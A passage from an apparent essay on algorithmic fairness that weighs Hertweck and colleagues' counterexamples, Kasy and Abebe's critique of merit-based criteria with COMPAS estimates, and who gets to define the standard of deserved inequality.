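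This suggests that, if the measurements are accurate, selection rates should be equal if and only if the groups have equal potential and unjust influences have made their abilities unequal. The word "unjust" matters because some people consider certain influences innocent, such as parents reading bedtime stories to their children, even if parents in some cultures do this more often. Personal choices can also justly lead to different abilities. But Hertweck and colleagues doubt that choices alone could explain a difference between whole groups with equal potential. Roemer compares ranks for a similar reason.

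They reject the general rule because of two counterexamples. In the first, poverty caused by discrimination forces many mothers in one group to live near factories, where pollution gives more of their children a severe congenital disorder. A treatment before birth prevents the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and doctors can predict perfectly who needs it. Suppose 40 of 1,000 children in the poorer group and 10 of 1,000 in the other group need treatment. Treating 25 in each group would equalise the treatment rates, but 15 children would develop the disorder and another 15 would have migraines from a treatment they didn't need. None of the 2,000 children would have any reason to prefer this to treating exactly those who need it, even though the difference in need is unjust.

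In the second counterexample, drones rescue people from a flood. Flights to the crowded city save more lives than flights to the suburbs, so a system that maximises survivors gives people in the city, say, ten times the chance of rescue. One ethnic group lives mainly in the city and another mainly in the suburbs, but no injustice led them to live there. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness still supports equal chances of rescue, because everyone needs rescuing equally and nobody deserves to drown for living in a suburb. They concede that this case is less decisive and that the best system would compromise between equal chances and saving more lives.

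The two cases are easier to reconcile if we ask what J should be. Children who will develop the disorder have a stronger claim to treatment, even though the disorder has an unjust cause, so J is need and the groups differ in it. Everyone in the flood has the same J. An unjust history supports equal selection rates only when it undermines a claim otherwise justified by a present difference. It might undermine Tom's claim to a university place based on his higher score, but not a sick child's claim to treatment.

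### Merit as the decision-maker's aim

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object that most statistical definitions of fairness equate it with equal treatment of people of equal merit. Merit here means whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity. An employer who could perfectly identify the productive applicants, and hired exactly those, would satisfy both separation and sufficiency, and so would count as fair however unequal the groups were and whatever had caused the inequality.

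Kasy and Abebe use an example like the following to show that fairness can improve while inequality grows. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 80 in one group and 60 in the other are productive. An employer who cannot tell who is productive hires everyone, because this is profitable. The employer then buys a perfect test and hires only the 140 productive applicants. Before the test, 80 per cent of the people hired from one group and 60 per cent from the other were productive, which violates sufficiency. Afterwards, everyone hired is productive, but 20 people in one group and 40 in the other have no job. Both ways of hiring satisfy separation, so by that criterion fairness did not change.

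Kasy and Abebe also used the COMPAS records to estimate how long defendants would spend in jail under different risk scores. In one scenario, they lowered every black defendant's score by one point and raised every white defendant's by one. In another, they gave the highest score to everyone who later reoffended and the lowest to everyone else.

| Scores | Share of high-risk defendants who reoffended (black, white) | Average days in jail (black, white) | Racial gap in days | Days separating the middle half of defendants |
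|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67%, 55% | 49.1, 36.9 | 12.2 | 23.8 |
| Actual | 64%, 60% | 53.0, 29.5 | 23.5 | 25.0 |
| Perfect prediction | 100%, 100% | 65.9, 42.9 | 23.0 | 59.9 |

The shares of defendants who reoffended become more equal from one row to the next, so the scores become fairer in the sense of sufficiency. Inequality among defendants as a whole grows, especially with perfect prediction. The racial gap nearly doubles between the first two rows but hardly changes after that. These estimates rely on the strong assumption that, among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, scores were assigned as if at random.

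Someone who thinks reoffending justifies more time in jail could accept the last row as a large but deserved inequality. Kasy and Abebe would ask what led more black defendants to reoffend, and would judge the scores by their effect on people's lives. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, gives a case where the merit itself is easier to question. A company denies promotion to two black employees because an algorithm predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives, which may leave them less free to work outside regular hours. An economist finds no bias, since the algorithm maximises profit as intended.

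### Who fixes J

The neutral definition of J avoids part of this objection, because J is whatever justifies unequal outcomes, not whatever the employer wants. A critic of the company can deny that freedom from caring duties is merit, in which case the promotions may be undeserved even if they maximise profit. A critic of the university can define J as rank.

Kasy and Abebe also complain that fairness ignores inequality outside the decision and inequality within groups. Choosing a broader U, such as applicants' income after the decision instead of the job offer, partly answers the first complaint. The second applies to fair equality of chances, which compares group averages, but not to the definition of undeserved inequality, which compares individuals.

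However, someone still has to choose J and U, usually the institution that makes the decisions. In Baumann and Heitz's procedure, a bank could decide for itself which applicants have a claim to a loan. The available records also influence these choices, since a company knows how much its employees sell but probably not how hard it was for each of them to learn to sell. Kasy and Abebe therefore ask who owns the data and who chooses the objective. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) similarly argues that we should examine decision systems in their organisational and political contexts.

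Kasy and Abebe suggest inferring from decisions whose interests they favour. Suppose a city spends £500 on training for a man who will gain £1,000 from it, but refuses to spend £500 on a woman who would gain £2,000. If the city is weighing benefits against costs, it must value each pound he gains at 50p or more and each pound she would gain at 25p or less. This calculation requires an estimate of what each person would gain, but the city does not have to state what it regards as merit.

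Another response is to make reducing inequality the aim of the decision. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) describes a hiring committee whose applicants are mostly of one gender, although men and women are equally interested in applying. The committee chooses which career fairs to attend so as to make the applications more equal. Because its aim is to reduce the inequality it measures, it cannot call a decision successful just because it was profitable. But Bynum and colleagues start with a disparity that they already consider unfair. If the committee thought that the difference reflected merit, it would have no reason to use their method.

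The university and the poor school could disagree in the same way. The university, using the score as J, finds no undeserved inequality in its admissions, while the school, using rank as J, finds a gap of 30 points. Both apply the definition correctly, but the university decides whom to admit. The school's choice of J would affect Maya only if the university accepted it or a body with authority over the university, such as a legislature, imposed it.
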